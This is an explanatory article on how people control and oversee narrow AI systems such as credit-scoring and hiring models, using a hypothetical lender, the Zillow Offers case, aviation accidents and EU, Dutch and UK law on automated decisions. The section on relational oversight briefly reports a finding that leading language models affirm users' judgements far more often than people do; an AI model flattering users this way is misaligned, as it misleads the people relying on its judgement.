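# Human control of narrow AI in business processes

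## What it means for people to control a narrow AI system

A narrow AI system is a computer system built or set up for one defined task, such as predicting whether a borrower will repay a loan. Banks use such systems to score loan applications, insurers to sort claims, retailers to forecast demand and employers to screen applicants. Many of these systems use machine learning, in which software derives its rule for making predictions from past examples. A common claim is that people remain in control of the systems' datasets and algorithms.

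*Humans Outside the Loop* (2023) makes the strongest version of the claim that people control narrow AI systems. It argues that people exert control when they select the data, design the decision, and train, test and tune the system, and again when they manage it in use. These are all human choices, but whether they amount to control depends on when people make them and who can still change them once the system is running.

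### From past records to a decision

Ordinary software follows instructions a programmer has written. According to New York City's primer on AI, this works well for sorting a list of names but badly for identifying fraudulent card transactions, which vary too much for explicit rules. Machine learning uses examples instead of rules written by a programmer.

A hypothetical lender receives 10,000 loan applications a week, and a model recommends approving or refusing each one. To build the model, the lender's data scientists gathered records of past loans, choosing which years and products to include. Each record needed a label, the recorded outcome that the model is trained to predict, and somebody had to define it. For example, missing three payments in the first year might count as a default, but paying late twice might not. A learning algorithm then adjusted the numbers inside the model until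 its predictions fitted the labels closely enough. The data scientists chose the algorithm, the facts about each applicant that it could use, and the measure of a close enough fit.

When a new application arrives, the model turns the applicant's details into a score, perhaps a 7% chance of default. The lender sets a threshold, which is the score at which the recommended action changes. The system would recommend approving this applicant if the lender refuses people above 8%, but refusing her if the cutoff is 6%. The lender also decides in advance whether a recommendation triggers a letter at once or goes to a reviewer first.

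*Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) describes a recruitment scenario in which job candidates answer questions on video and a model scores their facial expressions, choice of words and tone of voice. The model is trained on interviews with current employees and those employees' annual performance evaluations, so the labels are managers' past opinions of other people. The employer sets the passing score, and the software compiles the shortlist. Nobody explains the scores to the candidates or the employer. The employer therefore has some say over the data and the passing score but cannot tell a rejected candidate why she failed.

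If reviewers at the lender checked every file in full, they would find 3% of the model's recommendations wrong, or 300 a week. A recommendation is wrong in this sense if a careful reviewer with the whole file would reverse it. A recommendation to lend is not wrong just because the borrower later loses his job and defaults. The lender has five reviewers, who each work 35 hours a week, and a full review takes six minutes. They can therefore fully review 1,750 applications a week, a little more than a sixth of the total.

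### Oversight, control and the loop

Firms and regulators often use "oversight" and "control" interchangeably, but *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) separates them. Following management research, it defines control as "the capacity to initiate, constrain, circumscribe, or terminate action". In its account, people exercise control before or while a system acts, whereas oversight happens afterwards or takes the form of policy and governance. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight more broadly, as a deliberate activity in which people monitor a system and intervene when needed. It judges oversight's effectiveness by whether harm becomes less likely and less severe.

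The two definitions differ on whether oversight includes intervening, but in practice both imply that watching prevents nothing unless the watcher can act or can reach someone who can. A credit manager at the lender exercises oversight when she reads a monthly chart of defaults. She has control only if she can also start, limit, change or stop what the model does, for instance by moving the threshold.

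Managers partly decide where the system ends. Manheim and Homewood give the example of an automated production line with human quality inspectors. A firm can describe it as a machine plus a separate check on the machine, or as one system that includes people. Similarly, if the lender's five reviewers are part of its lending system, a wrong refusal that they miss is a failure of the lender's control. If they are outside it, the lender should say that it has an automated system and inspects only part of its output.

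Another set of terms describes people by their position relative to the "loop" in which a system takes in information, decides and acts. Singapore's data protection regulator, the PDPC (2018), described a person who relies on the system but makes the final decision as "in the loop", and a person as "out of the loop" if the system decides alone from a pre-determined set of scenarios. A person "over the loop" had already made a choice and let the system suggest ways to carry it out. The second edition of the PDPC's Model AI Governance Framework, published in January 2020, described this last role as supervisory. Usage still varies. *'Human-in-the-Loop' Is Not a Magic Wand*, an article from the professional network DPEX Network, distinguishes people "on the loop", who monitor a running system and step in at exceptions, from people "over the loop", who govern the system as a whole.

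The lender could use any of these arrangements, or several at once:

- In the loop, the five reviewers sign off all 10,000 recommendations. Each file gets 63 seconds.
- On the loop, the recommendations take effect by themselves and the reviewers pull out cases that look doubtful. They can read 1,750 of them properly.
- Over the loop, managers read no individual files. They set the threshold, decide which loans the model may score, and decide whether it stays in use.

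The labels describe a person's position but not how much power the person has. Manheim and Homewood warn that a person whose job is to approve a decision the computer has already made gives an automated process only the appearance of human oversight. They accept that a person in the loop can have real control, but they want a substantive argument that the arrangement the firm has built provides it.

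### Meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, where campaigners wanted more than the mere presence of a person. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, gave the phrase a philosophical basis and extended it to other automated systems. In their view, a person in the loop may be able to influence some parts of a process but not the morally weightier ones. The person may also have too little information, or too few options, to do more than press a button when a light goes on.

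They set two necessary conditions for control. The first, tracking, requires a system to respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances and to the facts that bear on those reasons. A system meets this condition if its behaviour would have changed in the right way had the reasons or facts been different. They give the example of an image classifier that seemed to separate wolves from huskies but was responding to the snow in the background of most of the wolf photographs. It would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf.

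A credit model can fail in the same way. Suppose one broker used to send the lender mostly salaried applicants, who repaid well, and the model learned to rely heavily on the broker's code. When the broker starts sending riskier applicants, they still get good scores, because the model fitted the past records using the broker's identity rather than the borrowers' own characteristics.

The second condition, tracing, requires that at least one person who designs or works with the system understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may legitimately hold them to account for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the gap that opens when one person understands the system and another accepts responsibility for it. At the lender, a data scientist might know that the model is unreliable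 for self-employed applicants but regard lending decisions as the credit manager's business. The credit manager accepts that the decisions are hers but believes the model is reliable for those applicants, so neither of them satisfies the condition, though both are conscientious.

Neither condition requires a person to take part in every decision, and this is the strongest support for the common claim in the theory. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss Roorda's argument that a weapon can stay under control with no operator at the moment of attack, as long as commanders followed a proper targeting procedure before deploying it. They agree that control can work across distance and time, but not that existing procedures are enough, because obliging commanders to assess a complex system does not ensure that they are able to. Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation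 of Meaningful Human Control*, likewise counts designers and regulators, who are far from the operation, among the people who can exert control. So a data scientist's early choices can be part of real control, provided somebody understands their effects in the conditions where the model now works.

A system that people control in this sense can still do harm. A commander who knowingly uses a weapon that cannot be used within the laws of war, and gets the result he wanted, has meaningful control of it and is therefore culpable. A lender that deliberately used its model to steer poor applicants into expensive loans would also have meaningful control and be culpable for the same reason.

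Tracking and tracing are hard to turn into a specification. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues therefore derived four properties that a development team can work on:

1. The system has an explicit "moral operational design domain", which sets out where it can work and where it ought to, and it stays inside those limits. The lender's model can produce a score for a small-business loan. If the lender built it for personal loans, it should not.
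2. People and the system have compatible representations of the task and of each other's limits. They do not if the model predicts missed payments while the reviewers read its score as a judgement on whether the applicant can afford the loan.
3. People have the ability and authority to act on their responsibility. Ability should be no smaller than authority, and authority no smaller than responsibility. A manager with the final say over hiring who merely signs the recommendations has authority without the ability to use it.
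4. Explicit links connect what the system does to people who are aware of their moral responsibility. Whoever sets the lender's threshold should know at the time that he answers for its effects, and anyone who investigates a refusal later should be able to find out who set it.

The researchers consider the properties necessary but not sufficient, and treat each as a matter of degree without specifying how much is enough in a given setting. Specialists from several disciplines developed the list through structured discussion. They illustrated it with two scenarios but did not test it on a working system.

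### Four conditions for a person who oversees

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) focus on the person overseeing the system. They take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and argue that overseers are effective if and only if they have causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. On their account, the first three also make overseers morally responsible. "Effective" means effective enough for the context, so the same arrangement might be adequate for recommending films but not for deciding on loans.

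Causal power is the power to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. Mere observers lack it, as do people who have only what Sterz and colleagues call "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work. A reviewer at the lender has causal power over a case if her override replaces the model's recommendation before the refusal letter goes out, but she has a pseudo-option if the override only adds a note to the file. Some evidence suggests that people feel this difference. *Don't blame me* (2026) describes a drone experiment in which participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and perceived a weaker causal link between themselves and a crash, than participants with a meaningful choice. These findings concern how participants saw their own part, not how many crashes they could prevent.

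Epistemic access means knowing enough about what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions exist and what each would lead to. This knowledge doesn't have to be perfect. A reviewer with the whole file and six minutes for a full review can know enough to judge the case, but one who must sign off every recommendation has 63 seconds for each and usually won't.

For Sterz and colleagues, a person has self-control if he can decide on any course of action open to him and follow it through, which includes keeping his attention on the task. Their example is someone who monitors a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders. Signing off loans could be similarly uneventful. At 63 seconds a file, each reviewer checks 400 files in a seven-hour day, and on average 12 of those have a wrong recommendation. Automation bias, the tendency to follow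 an automated output despite evidence against it, adds to the difficulty.

Fitting intentions, the least technical of the four, require the reviewer to want to reduce the risk, with due regard for other people's interests. Her job may give her reasons not to. Sterz and colleagues describe a recruiter who is supposed both to prevent unfairness and to invite only the best-scoring candidates. A bonus for closing files quickly would create a similar conflict for the lender's reviewers. So might having to write a report after each override, if it led them to let doubtful recommendations stand. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), a study based on co-design workshops, concedes that designers may be unable to stop people with bad intentions, but suggests that motivating and satisfying work makes good intentions more likely.

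### Why the first choices are not enough

The common claim is that people *remain* in control, so the claim has to hold after the system goes into use. Suppose the data scientist who chose the lender's records and algorithm finished in January and moved to another team. The broker changed its clientele in June, and it is now October.

The developer's choices still affect every score, so she is one of the causes of the wrong recommendations. To have causal power, however, she would have to be able to avert the harm now, and she no longer has access to the live model. She knows only the state of the records in January, and she could not have learned about June from them. Self-control concerns the courses of action open to a person, and no decision about October's applications reaches her. She may have had excellent intentions when she built the model, but they do not give the lender anyone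 whose current job is to look for the harm and reduce it.

The data scientist may still be responsible for what happened in October. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven use the case of a drunk driver who is responsible for a crash because he chose to drink beforehand. Similarly, if the data scientist knew in January that the broker's code was a poor guide and used it anyway, she is partly to blame. But the driver was not in control of the car when it crashed, so a person can be responsible for an outcome without being in control when it happens.

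People can control some machines through design choices alone. Manheim and Homewood give the example of fuel injector pump controllers, which work too fast for anyone to supervise. Engineers control them in advance by formalising the relevant conditions and building in limits. The lender can do the same for part of its process with a rule that blocks every automatic approval above a fixed sum, which works as well in October as it did in January. Predicting repayment is different because the relation between applicants' details and whether they repay can change after the model is trained. Manheim and Homewood note that, in control theory, controllability depends on a known system and sufficient feedback. The lender therefore needs someone in October who receives that month's results and has the authority to move the threshold, retrain the model or withdraw it.

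## Controlling one task and controlling the whole process

The lender's reviewers and credit manager control different parts of lending decisions. Task-level control is the power to accept, change or reject the system's output in a single case. Process-level control is the power to set the goal, data, model, thresholds, case routing and remedies that shape all cases. A firm can have a lot of one kind of control and almost none of the other.

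Suppose the lender sends 1,750 applications a week to its five reviewers, as many as they can read in full, and lets the model decide the other 8,250. A reviewer can override any recommendation she sees, but she has no say in how the lending process works. The model predicts missed payments. If she thinks it should predict whether a borrower can repay without hardship, she can override individual decisions but cannot change what the model predicts. When the credit manager lowers the threshold, the reviewer can approve newly refused applicants only if their applications are sent to her. She does not choose which applications she receives or how long she has for each. Appeals go to the complaints department instead of back to her.

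She also sees few of the wrong recommendations. If they are spread evenly across all applications, only about 50 of the week's 300 are in the files that reviewers read. Even if all five reviewers caught every error in those files, the other 250 would go uncorrected.

The opposite failure occurs when managers control every setting but nobody can correct an individual case. The credit manager can change the threshold in an afternoon, and the lending committee above her can withdraw the model. An applicant who earns £30,000 a year phones about a refusal, and the complaints officer sees that the lender recorded her income as £3,000. The software gives him no way to correct the record or replace the decision. The model scored the applicant at 30%, so the credit manager could approve her only by raising the threshold to 30%, which would also approve everyone else up to that score.

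### Layers of oversight

Gaube and colleagues' framework makes a similar division between a task layer and an oversight layer. The task layer consists of the task, the AI system, any people who work with it, and the rules and structures around them. The oversight layer consists of the people who monitor that work and can intervene, together with their own task, tools and organisation. One person can fill several of these roles. A lender's reviewer is in the task layer when she decides an application, and in the oversight layer when she reports that the model is repeatedly wrong about a certain kind of applicant.

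They argue that effective oversight often needs at least three layers of its own:

- Real-time oversight deals with single outputs before they do harm. A reviewer who reverses a refusal before the letter goes out is doing this.
- Systemic oversight looks at many cases together and changes the model, the task, the people or the organisation to prevent future harm. An example is a data scientist who notices that one broker's borrowers default unusually often and retrains the model.
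- Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual obligations. A compliance officer might read complaints from refused applicants and order the lender to change the model.

Overseers in every layer go through the same loop. They monitor the work, assess the risk against the goals of oversight, decide whether to act, intervene, and monitor the effects. Gaube and colleagues illustrate this with a hospital tool that looks for bleeding in head scans. A radiologist notices a wrong output, judges that it endangers the patient, decides to override it and changes the report. To protect later patients, a clinical safety officer reviews the pattern of errors across patients, a committee limits the tool to certain patient groups, and the clinical lead suspends it for the affected conditions and reports to the vendor.

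The loop can break at any point. Overseers may not receive the relevant information, may overlook or misread it, or may have no feasible way to act on it. The lender's broker problem, described earlier, breaks the loop in two places. Reviewers see whole files, so they might notice that the broker's new applicants look weaker than their scores, but they have no power to change the model. The credit manager can move the threshold, but her monthly chart does not separate defaults by broker. Gaube and colleagues allow an overseer who cannot deal with a risk to raise a flag to another layer, but this would work at the lender only if someone there were ready to receive the flag.

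### Three overseers and one hiring system

Gaube and colleagues turned the framework into a template for documenting oversight, and teams of co-authors filled it in for hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnostics. In the hiring case, applicants record answers to interview questions, software transcribes them, and a model trained on 1,000 earlier applicants scores each person's fit from 0 to 100%. Poor audio makes the transcripts less accurate, especially for applicants whose first language is not English, which can lower their scores.

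A hiring manager oversees individual cases with a tool that warns of transcription errors and bad audio. She can ignore the score from the scoring module and judge the applicant herself. A technician monitors technical benchmarks and fairness measures for whole groups, and a compliance officer assesses whether reported problems concern fairness. Only the technician and the compliance officer can stop the module.

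Documenting these roles revealed a risk of diffuse responsibility, with each overseer relying on another. Gaube and colleagues mention two designated overseers in their summary, but the completed template lists three roles. The hiring manager might ignore a few bad scores, assuming that the technician has noticed the trend. The technician, whose benchmarks are still within bounds, might leave fairness to compliance, while the compliance officer waits for a report. All three can use their discretion, and no stated condition requires anyone to stop the module. The blank template has an entry for the overseers' authority, but the team left it out of the hiring version, so readers have to infer from the list of interventions who can stop the module.

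The air traffic control case gives front-line staff more power. Controllers and their supervisors can both override a recommendation and disable a malfunctioning system. But the case study also lists unclear responsibility between controller and supervisor as a way for oversight to fail, which suggests that giving more people the power to stop a system does not settle who should use it. All four cases are paper exercises by people who helped to develop the framework. They show that the template can reveal gaps, but not that organisations using it prevent more harm.

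### Mapping the decisions

A firm can look for the same gaps with a simpler map of its decisions:

1. Follow one case from its arrival to the last possible remedy, and write down every point at which the outcome could have been different. Do this once for a case that a reviewer sees and once for a case that the system settles alone.
2. For each of those points, add the earlier choices that shaped it, such as the threshold, the training data and the time allowed.
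3. For every decision, record what somebody decides, who decides it, on what information, who can change it, how fast, and who hears of a problem. Enter a current post-holder. "The business" cannot change a threshold.
4. Ask each person on the map whether they could make the change this week, and correct the entry if they could not.

The lender's map might look like this:

| Decision | Who decides | On what information | Who can change it | How fast | Who hears of a problem |
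|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the model predicts | Lending committee | Data scientists' proposal | Lending committee | Next quarterly meeting, then retraining | Nobody |
| Whether the model uses the broker's code | Data scientists | Loan records up to January | Data scientists | Six weeks | Nobody |
| The threshold | Credit manager | Monthly chart of defaults | Credit manager | Same day | Credit manager |
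| Which applications reviewers see, and for how long | Operations manager | Weekly volume and staffing | Operations manager | One week | Operations manager |
| Outcome of the 1,750 reviewed applications | A reviewer | The whole file | The reviewer | Before the letter goes out | Operations manager |
| Outcome of the other 8,250 | The model | Application form and credit record | Nobody | Never | Complaints officer, if the applicant complains |
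| What happens after a complaint | Complaints officer, who can explain a refusal but not reverse it | The complaint and the recorded details | Lending committee, by changing the procedure | Next quarterly meeting | Complaints officer |
| Whether the model stays in use | Lending committee | Annual report | Lending committee | Next quarterly meeting | Credit manager |

The most obvious gap is in the row for the 8,250 automatic outcomes, which nobody can correct. Other gaps appear only when the lender compares columns. Reviewers who suspect the broker's applications tell the operations manager, who can change the reviewers' workload but not the model. The data scientists could remove the broker's code, but nobody tells them about the suspicions. The information column also has a weakness, because the credit manager's chart of defaults covers only people who received loans and so omits anyone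 wrongly excluded by too strict a threshold.

Speed matters as much as authority. If the data scientists started removing the broker's code today, the model would settle another 49,500 applications before the new version was ready in six weeks. The lender needs someone who can act sooner, for example by sending all of that broker's applications to a reviewer. But the reviewers' 175 hours a week are already full, so each added application displaces another.

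Some problems can be fixed with small changes. Reviewers could report suspicious patterns to the data scientists as well as to the operations manager. The complaints officer could be allowed to correct a record and send the application to a reviewer, which would give the woman whose income was misrecorded a remedy without changing the threshold for everyone else.

### Zillow's home-buying business

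The American property website Zillow started a business called Zillow Offers in 2018 (Fortune, 2021). Zillow bought homes directly from their owners, renovated them and resold them. Both the pricing of each house and the settings for all of them mattered in this business.

On its earnings call of 2 November 2021, Zillow Group (2021) said that its home-buying business depended on forecasting house prices three to six months ahead, and that it had aimed to stay within two percentage points of breakeven. Its results swung from a gain of 5.76 points in the second quarter to an expected loss of five to seven points in the fourth. In the third quarter it bought 9,680 homes and sold 3,032, as Michigan Public (2021) reported, and it wrote down the value of its unsold homes by $304 million. Zillow closed the business and said it would cut about a quarter of its workforce.

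Zillow's executives blamed volatile forecasts and a shortage of capacity, but they also said they had chosen to buy faster after a good first quarter, when their forecasting was not keeping up with rising prices. When the rise slowed, the company had agreed to pay more for many homes than it now expected to sell them for.

Claims about how people adjusted the prices come mainly from a shareholder lawsuit. *Jaeger v. Zillow Group, Inc* (2022), an order from the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington, summarises the shareholders' complaint and treats its factual allegations as true, as the law requires at that stage. According to the complaint, a pricing expert used to adjust the algorithm's valuation, and further models then estimated how long the home would take to sell and how its value would change. In February 2021 Zillow removed the expert from the initial offer in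 some markets. The chief executive had set a target of 5,000 homes a month, and when purchases fell behind, Zillow began Project Ketchup. It added "overlays" that raised offers above both the algorithm's and the analysts' figures, by an average of 4% to 8% between about June and August 2021.

Zillow denied fraud. Its lawyers described a disclosed business risk that had not worked out, in a court filing quoted in KSL's *US Supreme Court won't hear Zillow's bid to escape investor class action*. The company does not seem to dispute that overlays existed. It argued that it did not reveal their use until later in November 2021, according to a 2025 appeals court ruling attached to its Supreme Court petition (Zillow Group, 2026). Claims about how large the overlays were and how much of the loss they caused remain allegations. A trial will probably never resolve them, because Zillow agreed in October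 2026 to settle the case for $212.5 million, as Corso (2026) reported in *Zillow To Pay $212M To Exit Investors' Home-Flipping Suit*.

On the undisputed facts, Zillow's managers exercised process-level control when they chose the pace of buying and later shut the business down. If the complaint is right, they also overrode the people who had task-level control. For example, if the algorithm valued a house at $405,000 and an analyst took off $5,000 for a bad roof, a 7% overlay would then add $28,000. The analyst would have corrected the valuation but had little influence on what Zillow paid.

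Raising offers may have been reasonable. American house prices had risen by a record 19.9% in the year to August 2021, according to Fortune, and a model that lagged behind them would have set offers too low. But adding the same increase to every offer made every purchase depend on prices continuing to rise, and analysts could not correct for that by reviewing one house at a time.

Closing the business did not end the losses at once, either. Zillow had already signed contracts to buy more homes, so it expected its stock to keep growing for the rest of the year. It also expected to write down a further $240 million to $265 million, mostly on those homes. A lender has the same problem, because withdrawing a model does not cancel the loans it has approved.

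### Who takes the blame

When an automated system fails, people often blame the operator closest to the failure, even if that person had limited control over the system. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names such operators after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone absorbs the blame, which protects the technology at the operator's expense.

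One of Elish's two main cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level the operators needed, so they inferred it from another tank. Because that tank stayed full, they thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Early headlines blamed human error. The operators had made the accident worse, but other people had designed the control room, and the plant's managers had known for weeks about the clogged pipe behind the first failure without shutting the reactor down.

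This could happen on a small scale at the lender. A reviewer approves an applicant from the broker, and the applicant defaults. An auditor finds the reviewer's initials on the file, but no one initialled the decisions to use the broker's code and to give her six minutes. An article on AIhub, a website about AI research, argues that blame is only part of the harm. It says some workers continually correct failures they have no authority to fix, while the firm treats their reports as training data rather than professional judgements and the system gets the credit for being reliable.

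Elish does not claim that this always happens. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave patients massive overdoses, and blame went to the software and the manufacturer. The operators could not have known about the malfunction, and the accidents became public only after months of investigation. Elish's evidence is a few prominent accidents and their news coverage, so it shows how misplaced blame can arise but not how often.

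### Matching responsibility to authority

The natural remedy is to give people authority that matches their responsibility, as Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues recommend. FedScoop's *Just having a ‘human in the loop’ is not AI governance*, an opinion piece about American federal agencies, calls for designated officials with the power to override or suspend a system. The lender could either give reviewers more authority or hold them responsible only for the files they had time to read. In the second case, the operations manager would answer for the time limit and the credit manager for the automatic decisions.

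Aviation shows why responsibility has to match control in practice as well as on paper. American rules make the pilot in command directly responsible for an aircraft and the final authority over its operation, but Elish argues that control has spread to engineers and automated systems while responsibility "has not scaled accordingly". Her other main case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the automation handed control to the pilots, and one of them pulled the nose up when he should have lowered it. The two junior pilots had spent most of their careers monitoring automated aircraft, and neither could tell from the controls what the other was doing. They had four minutes and twenty seconds to respond. The manufacturer knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but not yet on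 this plane. The crew had formal authority over the aircraft, but its design and their training left them badly placed to use it.

Zillow's executives showed that people with usable authority can still make bad decisions, and the hiring case suggests that people who share authority can end up waiting for each other to act. The remedy therefore needs a named person and a condition that obliges them to act. The lender could make the credit manager the model owner, with authority to change, restrict or withdraw the model. A reviewer who sees three doubtful approvals from the same broker in a week could pause automatic decisions on that broker's applications, and the model owner would have to respond by the end of the next working day. If any reviewer could stop the whole model, that power would be harder to use well, because stopping it would send 8,250 more applications a week to a team already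 at capacity.

### Oversight as a relationship between people

Assigning authority does not ensure that anyone discovers the problem. In *Humans-around-the-loop*, Banks (2026) argues that the quality of oversight depends on relationships between people as well as on the relationship between one person and a machine. She considers how professionals who use a system deal with one another, with its developers and with the people their decisions affect. On this view, a reviewer develops and maintains expertise by working with others.

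In the broker problem, each reviewer might see only two or three odd applications a week, too few to suggest a pattern. If the five reviewers discuss difficult files, they may notice that most came from the same broker. They do not know that the model relies on the broker's code. The data scientists do, but they do not know that the broker's clientele has changed. A conversation between the two groups could therefore reveal a fault that people in any single role on the map could not find alone.

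Banks worries that AI systems will make such conversations rarer, because a precise-looking score gives professionals less reason to ask a colleague. This is plausible but not well established for narrow systems. One study she cites found that leading language models affirmed users' judgements 49% more often than people did, but this finding does not carry over to systems that only produce a credit score. She proposes a theory but does not test whether better relationships reduce errors.

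This is also in tension with Gaube and colleagues, who insist that oversight never arises incidentally and that organisations must assign it explicitly. Good relationships cannot replace that assignment. Reviewers and data scientists who have lunch together every day will still not fix the model if neither group is allowed to change it, and friendly colleagues may each assume that another has reported the fault. The lender can combine the two approaches by scheduling a weekly meeting on difficult files and requiring the model owner to attend.

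Refused applicants are the hardest group to include, because they are outside the organisation and usually see only a letter. But the woman whose income the lender misrecorded knows something that nobody at the lender does, which is how much she earns. Her phone call helps the lender only if the person who answers can have her application decided again.

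## What the law requires of human involvement

The woman whose income the lender misrecorded may have a legal right to have a person look at her application again, depending on how the lender reached its decision to refuse her. European data protection law restricts significant decisions that a machine makes alone, so the lender needs to know how much a person must do before a decision stops being "solely automated". The EU's AI Act separately requires human oversight of certain systems even when a person makes every decision, so a firm can comply with one law and still break the other. The European Data Protection Supervisor, or EDPS (2026), notes in a checklist for EU institutions that both laws provide for human intervention, but in different contexts.

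### Decisions that a machine makes alone

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. One example in the regulation's preamble is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. The lender's model decides 8,250 applications a week without a reviewer. If the lender has customers in the EU as well as in Britain, Article 22 covers every EU applicant whom the model refuses this way.

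There are three exceptions. A firm may make solely automated decisions if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises them and lays down safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. A firm that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. The lender's complaints officer can explain a refusal but not reverse it, so a phone call to him is unlikely to count as human intervention.

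A decision is therefore not solely automated, and Article 22 does not apply, if a person plays a real part before it is made. If a person steps in only afterwards, the decision is still solely automated and the lender still needs one of the exceptions. The Dutch data protection regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, explained this to the country's tax authority in an August 2025 letter, *Toelichting op het verzoek om een plan te maken*. The regulator rejected the idea that the tax authority could profile people freely as long as an employee intervened after the decision.

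### The SCHUFA judgment

The leading case on credit scores is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), decided by the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU). Lawyers usually call it SCHUFA, after the German credit agency whose scores were at issue. SCHUFA estimates how likely people are to repay and sells the estimates to lenders and other businesses. A lender refused a loan to a woman identified as OQ after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and for the deletion of entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but refused to reveal the factors or their weights, citing trade secrecy. It also said that its business partners made the actual decisions.

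If SCHUFA was right that only the lender had made a decision, nobody had to explain the refusal properly. SCHUFA had no duty to explain how it calculated the score, and the lender could not do so because it did not know. The German court that referred the case called this a gap in legal protection.

The Court of Justice closed the gap by treating the score as the decision. It held that a credit agency makes an automated decision when it calculates a person's probability of repaying and a third party "draws strongly" on that figure when entering into, carrying out or ending a contract with her. The Court read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a calculation. It relied on the German court's finding that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low.

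After the SCHUFA judgment, a person's signature at the end of the process is weak evidence that a person made the decision. In a letter published by the Eerste Kamer (2025), the upper house of the Dutch parliament, the Dutch government interprets the judgment to mean that Article 22 applies when the outcome depends mainly on an automatically generated probability, even if a person takes the final decision.

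However, the Court did not put a figure on "strongly", and the case concerned a score that one company passed to another. The invented lender builds its own model and could explain it, so there is no comparable gap. It is less certain how the judgment applies to a firm whose own reviewers study the score together with the rest of the file.

### Uber and Ola

On 4 April 2023, eight months before SCHUFA, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided three cases that drivers had brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. In one, Uber had closed drivers' accounts after concluding that they had committed fraud. The drivers lost a significant part of their income and had no personal contact with the company, according to WageIndicator's *April 2023* summary of the case. *Uber judgment*, a note by the law firm BDK Advokati, adds that three of the four drivers received messages with no details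 of the alleged fraud, and that Uber called its decision final.

Uber argued that its employees had made the decisions. The court still found them solely automated, because Uber had not shown that the employees' part was much more than symbolic. Likewise, an initialled file in the lender's records proves that a reviewer opened it, but not what she read or whether she could have come to a different conclusion.

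The two other cases concerned the everyday management of drivers. One dealt with Uber's system for matching drivers to passengers, its upfront prices and its average ratings (WageIndicator). In the other, Ola drivers sought information about a fraud probability score, an "earning profile" and how Ola allocated journeys (WageIndicator). *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023), a commentary on all three rulings, reports that the court granted most of the drivers' requests for information. The court did not accept trade secrecy as a reason to withhold what drivers needed to understand the decisions (Eurofound, *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights*, 2023). Uber did not fully comply, and in October 2023 a court ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day of delay.

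### Dutch, British and Californian tests

The courts have said more about what is too little than about what is enough. The Dutch regulator has tried to fill in the rest. It consulted on a draft, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), in March 2025, and announced the final guidance that July in the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Better decision-making with AI* (2025). Its letter to the tax authority a few weeks later gives the test in one sentence: intervention is meaningful if a person's assessment, instead of the computer's, determines the consequences. The letter then sets out what that person needs:

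- Information. She has all the data relevant to the decision, including anything the affected person can add, and can take individual circumstances into account.
- Competence. She has the training to make the decision herself, and understands in outline how the system reaches its output and how her own judgement affects the result.
- Freedom to depart from the output. She can go against the system, and does so when necessary. If time pressure or a confusing system gets in her way, the decision may still count as solely automated.

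The consultation draft gives an example of a manager whose formal authority is useless in practice. He receives an automated alert that an employee is underperforming and sees at once that it concerns the wrong person, but nobody has shown him how to change the record. The draft also describes staff at Polish employment offices who rarely corrected an algorithm's profile of a jobseeker, because the system logged every change and they feared punishment. The draft sets no minimum time for a review, since more serious decisions may need longer. It raises concerns about reviews that begin only when the system has produced a complete answer, but says that a thorough analysis at that stage can be meaningful.

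A claim of human involvement may establish little, as the Dutch data protection regulator's findings at the country's tax authority suggest. The tax authority used more than 100 automated tools to select tax returns and other cases for closer attention. It reported human intervention for over three quarters of the tools and none for almost 15%. The regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, did not accept the larger figure as proof of compliance and told the tax authority to assess whether the intervention was meaningful. The figures come from the tax authority's own answers to a questionnaire, so they do not show how many of its employees were rubber-stamping.

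Britain put a similar idea into statute with the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. The new articles came into force on 5 February 2026. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, which means automated evaluation of someone's personal characteristics. Credit scoring is a form of profiling, so the more closely a reviewer's decision follows the score, the weaker the lender's claim that she was meaningfully involved. The Act does not list the information, skills or time she needs, but ministers can make regulations describing cases that do or do not count as meaningful involvement.

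The British and EU tests look similar, but failing them has different consequences. In the EU, the lender can issue a solely automated refusal only if one of the three exceptions applies. In Britain, it can generally make such decisions as long as it tells applicants about them and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Britain still has tighter limits on decisions that use sensitive data, such as health information.

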